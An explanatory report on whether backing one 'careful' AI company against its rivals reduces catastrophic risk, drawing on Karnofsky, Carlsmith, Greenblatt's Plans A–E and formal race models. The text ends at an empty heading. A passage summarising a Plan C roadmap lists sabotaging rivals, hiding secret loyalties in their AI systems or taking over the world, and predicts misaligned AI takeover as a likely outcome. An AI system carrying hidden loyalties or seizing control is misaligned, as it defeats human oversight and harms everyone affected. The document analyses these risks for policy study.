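# Backing one AI company against its rivals to reduce risk, and the difficulty of choosing whom to trust

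## What does it mean to back one AI company, and why do it?

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe try to reduce the risk by backing one AI company against the others. Backing a company means giving it money, labour, business, political support or public endorsement so that it gains on its rivals. These backers expect somebody to build very powerful AI whatever they do, and they would rather it were a careful company, meaning one that would give up more speed or profit than its rivals would to avoid catastrophe. People disagree about whether any existing company fits that description.

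Pretraining is the stage at which an AI model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Better pretraining makes a more capable model, so an engineer who fears AI but works on pretraining at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, helps to build the feared technology sooner. Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had such a job until September 2026, when he resigned and left the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards clearly carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance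 that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe, but he stayed in his job.

At the end of October 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and in mid-November he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. The job helps one competitor, though it does not involve making models more capable. Carlsmith (2025) explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and similar companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. In his view the benefits of advanced AI cannot currently justify that risk, and the only viable defence of trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He joined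 because he thinks a frontier company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He estimates that these outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He wrote as an incoming employee and listed salary and equity among the things that could bias his judgment.

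A frontier company builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google, with Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also competing. The people discussed in this report worry most about catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and, if it is capable enough, disempowers or kills humans in the process. A company's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current capability. A company spends its lead when it uses that time for safety work or delay instead of further capability. For example, a company six months ahead could in principle stop for six months before anyone caught up.

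### The forms of support

The most obvious way to back an AI company is to invest in it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX put $500 million into Anthropic, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also paid for projects meant to reduce the danger from AI. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that after FTX collapsed the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying the exchange's customers. Such an investor can profit even if the theory about safety is wrong, so outsiders can't easily judge the motive. A donor's motive is clearer, because a grant comes with no shares. Grants suit a developer organised as a charity, as OpenAI was when it started.

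Working for a company may help it as much as funding it, since few people know how to build these systems. Fortune (2024) described engineers who consider a company's attitude to safety when choosing an employer, and judged that Anthropic benefited most. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, had just moved there from OpenAI. Employees can help the company even if they don't work on pretraining, because a respected safety team attracts other recruits and reassures customers and officials. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already be hiring too many of the people who care about safety, and that the risks include groupthink and a reluctance to criticise the company. He joined anyway because he thought his particular work was better done there.

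Customers give support in smaller amounts. Their subscriptions and corporate contracts pay for researchers and computing power, and the revenue helps persuade investors. Commercial success also brings influence over policy. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) considers the company's strategy deeply flawed but counts this influence in its favour.

Political favour covers public contracts, helpful rules and restrictions on a rival. Supporters can apply it to one company or to all of a country's companies, and the two are often hard to tell apart. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report on Coxon's departure, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing with each other while both try to outpace Chinese developers, a race the Trump administration has been keen to win.

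Endorsement is the easiest kind of backing to give, and people often give it without meaning to. When someone known for worrying about AI takes a job at a company, outsiders may conclude that the company is safe. Carlsmith expected this when he joined Anthropic, and he published his disagreements with the company partly to limit it. He still thinks his choice carries some information, since he would feel less comfortable working at some of Anthropic's competitors.

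### The reasoning in its current form

Few defenders of the strategy call it their first choice. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes "Plan A", in which the world agrees to pause AI development, hopefully for decades, from "Plan C", which applies if there is no such agreement. Under Plan C, the companies that take misalignment seriously get as far ahead as possible. They then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, study how to make the most advanced systems safe, and release the result just before a less careful rival would overtake them. Alexander calls this dangerous but says it is hard to think of anything better once a global pause has failed. He also says it was the conventional wisdom among people working on AI safety until about 2023, when public alarm over ChatGPT made a pause look more achievable. He is arguing against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"),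 the position that a careful company should halt whatever its rivals do and that its worried employees should quit.

Anthropic reasons similarly about its own conduct. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards and reports the company must provide as its models grow more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued for the 2026 version on the grounds that if it slowed down to put protections in place while others did not, it would fall behind, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

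Critics object that anyone in the race can say this. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Plan C with the openly nationalist case for American dominance in AI. He writes that the tone differs, but both come down to the claim that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore accelerate. Alexander replied that his first choice is still a mutual pause by everyone, and his second is a pause among the more careful companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). That reply leaves open how an outsider could tell a careful company's reasons for speed from a careless company's, when both would give the same ones.

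Nate Soares, another critic, leaves open whether it can be moral for a company to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that it would do so more safely than its competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) argues that a company that does this must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, a backer would have to consider both how the company competes in the AI race and what it does to end the race.

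### Caution and competition

The disagreement predates the current rivalry between AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, described it in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. He expected that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would probably arrive this century, and he presented the two sides as different ways of thinking about how to prepare for it.

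In the caution frame, how and how fast people build such AI matters most. Karnofsky ranked the possible transitions, with misaligned AI as the worst. A world in which rival countries or coalitions hold extremely advanced technology and race to outgrow one another, perhaps to the point of war, was slightly better. A world where governments had negotiated limits beforehand was better still, and the best had enough coordination to put off every irreversible step while people decided together what they wanted. Someone who accepts this ranking will want to build trust between the major powers, discourage governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research, and press developers to think hard before they publish or scale up their work.

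In the competition frame, the most important question is who builds advanced AI first, because that government or company could end up making the crucial decisions about what follows. It matters whether the winner is an authoritarian state, and whether its leaders would understand the risks or use the technology to entrench one group's power. People who think they can judge these things tend to favour more AI investment in less authoritarian countries. They also favour "supporting and trying to speed up" the developers whose leaders seem likely to decide wisely.

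The caution and competition frames lead to conflicting advice. Under the caution frame, more money for AI research is harmful, haste is one of the main things to avoid, and cooperation is the better foreign policy. Under the competition frame, more money is beneficial if it reaches the right recipient, speed is often the goal, and confrontation is often the better foreign policy.

Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition for reasons that had little to do with its merits. Helping good people beat bad people is more rousing than helping everyone avoid a bad outcome that nobody intended, such as one caused by sloppy design. He expected people to be overconfident about which countries, organisations or individuals were the good ones. Speeding up a favoured developer is also much more lucrative and exciting than restraint. People readily fear falling behind a frightening rival,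 whereas damage to the long-run future is abstract. The risk of misaligned AI is the hardest to take seriously, because it sounds like science fiction and listeners picture *The Terminator*. He worried that people would therefore play down misalignment and rush unsafe, unpredictable systems into use. Karnofsky offered all this as his own expectation, without data, though psychologists can test the point about overconfidence.

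Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames", competition and caution, and said he was quite uncertain which was more useful, if either was. He thought the choice depended largely on how hard it is to align AI, that is, to build systems that do not end up with harmful goals of their own. People who think alignment is very hard lean heavily towards caution, because they want as much time as possible and no race. People who think it is easy, or that the question is confused, expect whoever builds advanced AI first to control it, so they care more about who that is. Specialists disagreed widely. Karnofsky cited an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%. He concluded that it was often very hard to say whether an action such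 as starting a new AI company made a good outcome more or less likely.

Backing a careful company combines the fear behind the caution frame with the remedy from the competition frame. Karnofsky allowed that a person might do this, wanting haste now so that one country gains a clear enough lead to slow down later. Applied to companies, this is close to Plan C. It makes most sense if alignment is moderately difficult. If alignment is easy, careless companies will mostly solve it too, and if it needs decades of research, a lead of several months will not be long enough. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than one month.

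Karnofsky has close ties to two of the competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, which bears on how to read him. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. According to Mathews and Goldman, he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the RSP, and he went on to lead the development of its 2026 version. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. His biography at the Carnegie Endowment discloses that he is financially exposed to both companies through his wife. His warning about competition ran against the commercial interest of both. His later writing, including a 2023 case for what a careful AI company could achieve, needs more careful reading because of these ties.

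### What has to be true

For the strategy to reduce the risk of catastrophe, five conditions have to hold together:

1. Being in front matters: the company that leads at the critical time can do something about the danger that a company further back cannot.
2. The leaders whom supporters favour would use that position well, even when doing so cost them money, prestige or the lead itself.
3. Supporters can tell who those leaders are, early enough for the help to count and with only the evidence that outsiders can get.
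4. The support does more to change who leads than to speed everyone up, although rivals may respond to a stronger competitor by hurrying.
5. The leaders stay good once they are powerful, when their backers may no longer have any hold over them.

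## How could a careful company in front reduce risk?

A careful company can reduce the risk of catastrophe without being the most advanced in the world. If its models are good enough to win customers, it can pay for safety research, set an example for other companies and advise governments. Other benefits depend on a lead, because the company needs time to act before its rivals reach the same capability. Spending months on safety work on the most dangerous systems, for example, requires a clear lead. A backer who wants that work can therefore justify more racing than one who wants well-funded safety research, which only requires the company to stay near the frontier.

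In 2023 Holden Karnofsky listed four things that could lower the risk from misaligned AI: alignment research, safety standards, information security, and a successful, careful AI company. He thought the last was the trickiest of the four and had the greatest potential for harm. He discussed the subject again in July 2025, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he worked for Anthropic, and he told listeners that he was not exactly a neutral party.

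### Benefits that need only a competitive company

A company with popular products can pay for safety research that its customers haven't asked for. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's annualised sales at $81 billion in November 2026, against about $70 billion for OpenAI. But Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that fiercer competition could force Anthropic to spend nearly everything on keeping up, and Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". He hopes that safety work partly pays for itself. He said many of Anthropic's best people joined to do that work, and that their talent gives the company some slack to spend on it.

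Karnofsky is most enthusiastic about practices that other companies copy. The careful company tries a promising safety measure, finds out what breaks, and improves it until a competitor could adopt it without much burden. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic system that makes it harder to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. He compares the process to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal.

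His confidence comes partly from his work on farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, where he funded campaigners who asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed quickly, and he roughly estimates that they have kept at least half of their pledges. He thinks the campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals. Likewise, if making AI safe turns out to be expensive, a good example won't persuade a company that cares mainly about winning.

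When a practice does spread, it is also hard to tell how much a careful company's example contributed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is now common in the industry. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people see it as a commercial innovation that makes AI more useful. If they are right, other companies would probably have adopted it anyway.

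Staff who worry about misalignment can also gain experience and credibility at a competitive company, then take both to other companies or into government. Officials considering a new rule want to know how it would affect business and the economy, and a company can tell them with some authority, although nonprofits have the advantage of seeming neutral. The company can also publish evidence about how its models behave in tests and in daily use, which can be valuable even if no competitor changes anything.

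These benefits remain even if the company is second or third. In 2023 Karnofsky thought a careful company could make large profits without releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had, so it need not speed up AI much. Anthropic does not keep to that limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a new record for general capability. In the 2025 interview Karnofsky argued that having the most powerful or most popular models makes a company much better able to provide these benefits. This argument supports staying close to the frontier but gives only weak support for advancing it.

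### How one practice spread

Responsible Scaling Policies are the best test of whether competitors copy a careful company. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In such a policy, a company makes conditional promises, such as ensuring that users can't easily get around its safeguards if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon.

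Anthropic adopted its RSP that year. OpenAI then wrote a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind wrote a Frontier Safety Framework. By 2025, Wiblin described these policies as perhaps the dominant approach to managing risk at almost all AI companies, and Karnofsky noted that even Elon Musk's company had one.

In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that a few companies would adopt an imperfect voluntary standard, and that the holdouts would then have more trouble attracting staff and customers. Governments would then hire people who had worked on the standard and copy much of it into law. In 2025 he said that most AI regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass was borrowing heavily from the practices and language of the companies' policies, though he found the overall prospects for regulation very disappointing. He helped invent these policies and works for a company that uses one, so he has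 reasons to rate their influence highly.

The policies have changed what companies do. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's security team got more staff after saying it could not meet the RSP without them. He also credits the policy with making the company prioritize Constitutional Classifiers. But he thinks this pressure works best when a target is difficult but achievable, and much less well when the only way to comply is to stop.

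Karnofsky says the policies were never intended to commit companies to stop whatever their rivals did, though many outsiders believed they did. METR's original guidance let a company go ahead if its competitors were doing so with equally capable and equally unprotected models, provided it was open about the situation. Competitors have therefore copied a way of planning and paying for protections without binding themselves to pause. For a binding pause, Karnofsky looks to a limit on development that applies to every competing company at once. He sees no way to make the risk from AI really low without government policy.

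### What if the careful company left the race?

Karnofsky disagrees with the many people who worry about AI and describe the race as a coordination problem, in which every company would prefer to slow down but keeps going because the others do. On that view, a careful company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky thinks many people in the industry don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown, mainly because fewer talented people would be working on AI. He would like progress to be slower, but he thinks losing careful people would do more harm than the delay would do good.

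Jacob Coxon's account is in tension with this, because researchers who carry on for fear of a faster competitor face that kind of coordination problem. Both descriptions may be true, since Coxon was talking about worried researchers and Karnofsky about people who would race regardless. Karnofsky accepts that if every leading company had an RSP, and each went ahead only because the others might, they should be able to solve the problem. But he thinks the right decision would change if even a couple of companies refused to cooperate.

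If he is right about those companies, withdrawal would not end the race. But staying in might not reduce the risk, because a strong competitor may also make its rivals hurry. Formal race models are meant to capture this effect.

### What a lead could buy

The largest hoped-for benefit is time to use AI for safety research. Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a company could run a great many of them at once. Karnofsky thinks even a few months of this could produce "millions of person-years" of work on alignment, risk assessment and security before anyone builds superintelligence. If a careless rival is only a week behind, the company has only a week to do this work before the rival has the same systems.

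A company several months ahead could also warn governments what a new generation of AI would do, before its rivals had built one. Even if the automated researchers can't find a way to make more advanced systems safe, they may still be able to demonstrate the danger convincingly.

The remaining hope is that safe AI systems will outnumber unsafe ones. Wiblin objected that the most reckless frontier company might decide the outcome, however well the others behaved. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Police officers work under many restrictions that criminals ignore, yet most countries keep reasonable order. If the leading companies' systems ran most of the economy and were more helpful than harmful, he would expect them to detect and contain unsafe ones.

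Karnofsky adds that this works only if the less responsible companies are behind. The comparison with policing is weaker where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons. And if AI research speeds up enough for one developer to pull far ahead, the careful companies' combined resources may not help much. Karnofsky thinks a good outcome is still more likely than not when the right side has most of the resources, but he is reasoning from human history, in which no criminal has been vastly more intelligent than the police.

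### A company's months and a government's years

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares what a company could do with its own lead to what governments could do. He ranks the possibilities by how much political will they require. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition to very powerful AI. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on the leading company to use up its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the company's leaders give little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, there is almost no serious effort.

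Ten years is at least thirteen times as long as a company would have under Plan C. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, though these are one forecaster's judgments and nobody can check them against past cases. He still concludes that people should focus on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a rough draft from 2026, describes what a company following Plan C would do. The company has a lead of one to twelve months, and its leaders would accept a slowdown of several months. It keeps making its models more capable until they could take over both AI research and safety research, because more capable models can do more useful safety work in the time available. It then stops and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy. When the company judges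 that the models are ready, it puts them in charge of developing their successors, keeping part of the lead in reserve so that the models don't have to rush.

Rivals are still catching up at that point, and the draft considers four responses. The company could give them an alignment method cheap enough that they would use it, stay ahead of them, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. Sabotage could mean hacking competitors, hiding secret loyalties in their AI systems or even taking over the world. Anyone who backs a company because of Plan C is therefore trusting its leaders with these choices as well as with a pause. According to the draft, even with responsible leaders, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

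An agreement between governments could provide far more time than any company's lead. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a version of Plan A in which the United States and China make a deal that each can verify. It would forbid the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI automates AI research, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Such a deal would be very hard to reach.

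### How large are the leads?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Epoch AI's scores and release dates also show how long Anthropic took to catch up with recent OpenAI models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and Anthropic passed its score eight weeks later. Anthropic took twelve weeks to pass GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. It came within a third of a point of GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, in just under seven weeks. The scores have margins of error of several points, so these intervals are approximate.

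By autumn the leading companies were even closer together. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Google's Gemini as the closest it had been to the frontier since February. On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and Parekh gives both models the same score.

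Other measures differ on which company is ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) kept Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in first place, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on professional tasks in fields such as chip design and finance. The order can also depend on the skill being tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found OpenAI's earlier model ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall but behind it at programming.

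On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's latest lead over OpenAI lasted about a week, far less than the two months at the bottom of Greenblatt's range. Release dates are an imperfect guide, because a company may have a much stronger model it hasn't released. Karnofsky thinks a lead could also grow if AI begins to do most AI research and the leading company benefits first, but he also said he didn't know whether Anthropic would still be a frontier company in a few years.

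The leading companies are further ahead of everyone else. In April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark scored about as well as GPT-5.2 Pro had four months earlier. In May Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored roughly as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused that spring, they might have had about four months before Meta caught up, which is within Greenblatt's range for Plan C. But all three would have had to agree to pause, and helping one of them beat the other two would not have gained that time.

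### Knowing when to stop

A company that has raced to the front may never recognise when to stop. In 2023 a reader raised this problem with Karnofsky, worrying that every developer would see itself as the careful one and treat that as a reason to keep going. Karnofsky had already made a similar point, that until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company can always argue that it must move fast and raise money now in order to do good later. He replied to the reader that people who constantly think about the risks should, in theory, be able to make a reasonable decision, but that in practice a lot of work remained to make a pause more likely, including work on safety standards.

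In 2025 he declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop. Speaking for himself, he said he would stop if a model could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since other companies and governments might take the announcement seriously or might laugh at it and continue the race. He also wanted future RSPs to drop promises to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite followed similar reasoning. This leaves the decision to whichever executives are in charge at the time, under the same competitive pressure that worried the reader.

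The draft roadmap for Plan C names a default stopping point but predicts that companies will go past it. According to the draft, they will probably increase capability too quickly, and AI systems will end up in charge because humans can no longer follow what is happening. The draft also considers a company that stops, lets its rivals overtake it, puts all its resources into safety research and offers the results to whichever company is in front. This sacrifice would show governments that the company believed its own warnings. The draft says this might look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight, but that chief executives are unlikely to accept it.

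## What do models of AI races say about helping one competitor?

Researchers use formal models to study whether a stronger competitor makes its rivals hurry. They specify what each company wants and what it can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own. Nobody can measure most of the inputs, so the models are more useful for working out the direction of an effect, and what it depends on, than for predicting its size.

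### A lead gives room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several companies competing to build the first powerful AI. Each company has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a company down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

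Each company values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the company gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the company doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes the model's assumption that a disaster hurts every company equally, whoever causes it.

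Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can be as safe as it likes up to that point without provoking a challenge:

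**leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1**

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.6, a careful company is second with 1.2, and both have an enmity of 0.8. The lead is 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If backers raise the careful company's capability to 1.4, it is still second, but the lead shrinks to 0.2. The leader then cuts its safety to 0.25, and the risk rises to 75%.

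If the backers had given the same help to the leader, its capability would have been 1.8 and its lead 0.6. Its safety would have risen to 0.75, and the risk would have fallen to 25%.

Backers of the second company might hope to push it into first place. In this example, adding 0.4 would only draw it level, and neither company could then take any precautions without falling behind. Adding 0.8 would give it the 0.4 lead that its rival had at the start, and the risk would again be 50%. Helping the second company therefore reduces the risk only if the help adds more than twice the original gap.

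Because Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level in November 2026, the formula implies that the winner would take hardly any precautions. Both companies clearly take some, so the result is not a literal forecast. But it is plausible that a closer race leads to fewer precautions, and this weakens the case for backing a company that is close behind the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when companies' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If everyone knows everyone's capability and µ is no greater than the enmity between companies, e, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), where n is the number of companies. If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 67% for two companies and 83% for five. Halving the enmity between two companies reduces the risk from 67% to 42% (calculated with a slightly longer formula, because µ is then greater than e). Armstrong and colleagues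 therefore suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

They were more surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. A company that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. For two companies with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is zero if neither knows its own capability or its rival's, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

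### When a leader might pause

The companies in that model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing as fast as possible). Each company's speed determines how fast its capability grows.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold rises at a constant rate, g, more slowly than a racing company's capability. The threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below it. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If development pauses above the threshold, the existing AI remains dangerous until the threshold catches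 up.

Until a disaster happens, each company's profits rise with its own capability, at rate α, and fall as its rival's capability rises, at a lower rate β. The companies care only about profit.

Fudenberg and Koh examine an equilibrium in which the company that is behind always races. Only the leader's capability affects the danger, so the follower can catch up and earn more without adding risk. If the leader pauses, both companies are safer, but it loses some of its lead. It may race to a certain distance above the threshold and then pause until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level, and if they are not too far above the threshold, they both wait for safety to catch up and then advance at the same rate as safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing. A company can therefore give up its lead purely out of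 self-interest, provided that the danger is high enough and its rival will cooperate later.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a company as it is under the actual, changing risk. There are three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The extra profit growth when both companies race outweighs the danger.
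- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. The danger is so great that a leader would gain from slowing down for a while even against a rival that never stopped.

In one of their examples g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. A company at the threshold has a small lead. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then paces too, both are permanently safe. If the rival would race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it keeps racing for a gain of about 1.5%.

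Giving one company more capability changes neither the boundaries nor the effective hazard. Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Greater patience can also help, because a patient company gives more weight to the greater danger later in a race, and this raises the effective hazard. A donor who funds safety research that everyone can use might therefore make pacing easier in a way that a supporter of one company can't. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing, at least when the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

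Economists disagree about whether a large enough danger restrains a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that companies race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because the winner gains so much and everyone shares the loss. Restraint is more likely in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a company can slow down, watch its rival and change course again.

Hidden capabilities reduce that chance. If new models stay secret for a fixed time before release, a company that breaks an understanding to pace can race unseen for that time. With a delay of six months and a g of 0.5, it would gain a lead worth three months of racing before its rival noticed. Below the lower boundary, companies won't pace whatever the delay, and above the upper boundary they can pace despite any delay. In the middle range, provided the hazard never gets too high, pacing can last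 only if the delay is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who work inside the companies and track their unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues warn that knowing about a rival can tempt a company to cut corners, but the companies in their model choose only once, so they can't use that knowledge to enforce restraint.

### One company's restraint and a common rule

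*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing companies with the same companies under a common rule that limits them all at once. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each also devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower development leaves more time to learn about safety before AI reaches each new level of capability.

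Companies have two reasons to go too fast. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a company is more likely to win it if it finishes early. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Second, a catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each counts only the damage to itself when it decides how fast to go. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

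In Gan's model, companies that race finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose that speed. The 69 months and the 6% follow from these and other assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%.

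Gan explains the gap by calculating how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, the monthly cost of waiting for profits. A company that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much, or 0.75 points. The contest adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

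The share of the gap in risk that comes from the contest depends on whether the calculation removes the contest before or after the hazard externality. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap and removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. In the case that starts from a 25% risk, the average is 44%.

Gan also calculates what happens if one company holds back while its two rivals choose their own speed. If none of them holds back, all three spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and the risk is 75%.

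| Share spent on capability research by the restrained company | Share chosen by its rivals | Risk if one company holds back | Risk if all three have the same limit | Part of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Limiting one company so tightly that it almost stops therefore reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, whereas the same limit on all three reduces it by 69. Most of the 18-point reduction comes from the restrained company no longer adding its own third of the hazard, rather than from its rivals slowing down in response. Gan's formula gives a risk of about 61% even if the rivals don't slow down at all.

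That may make unilateral restraint look better than it is, because the rivals in the model have a fixed supply of computing power and don't gain the restrained company's engineers, customers or investors. Karnofsky expects rivals to benefit in roughly these ways if a careful company leaves the race.

Rivals needn't slow down when one company does. Their response to a small change depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving company keeps. If the prize is large enough, rivals slow down when one company slows down and speed up when it speeds up. If the prize is smaller, they do the opposite. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary, where a small change by one company has no effect on the others. A backer who fears that a stronger careful company will make its rivals hurry can't use this model to find out whether it will, because nobody knows how large the prize is.

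The model can also be used to estimate how much it would help if a careful company developed safety methods that others copied. If these methods made safety research 25% more productive for everyone, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But the companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. A separate limit on the companies' speed would preserve more of the benefit, but the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 does not set one.

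### More competitors, or richer ones

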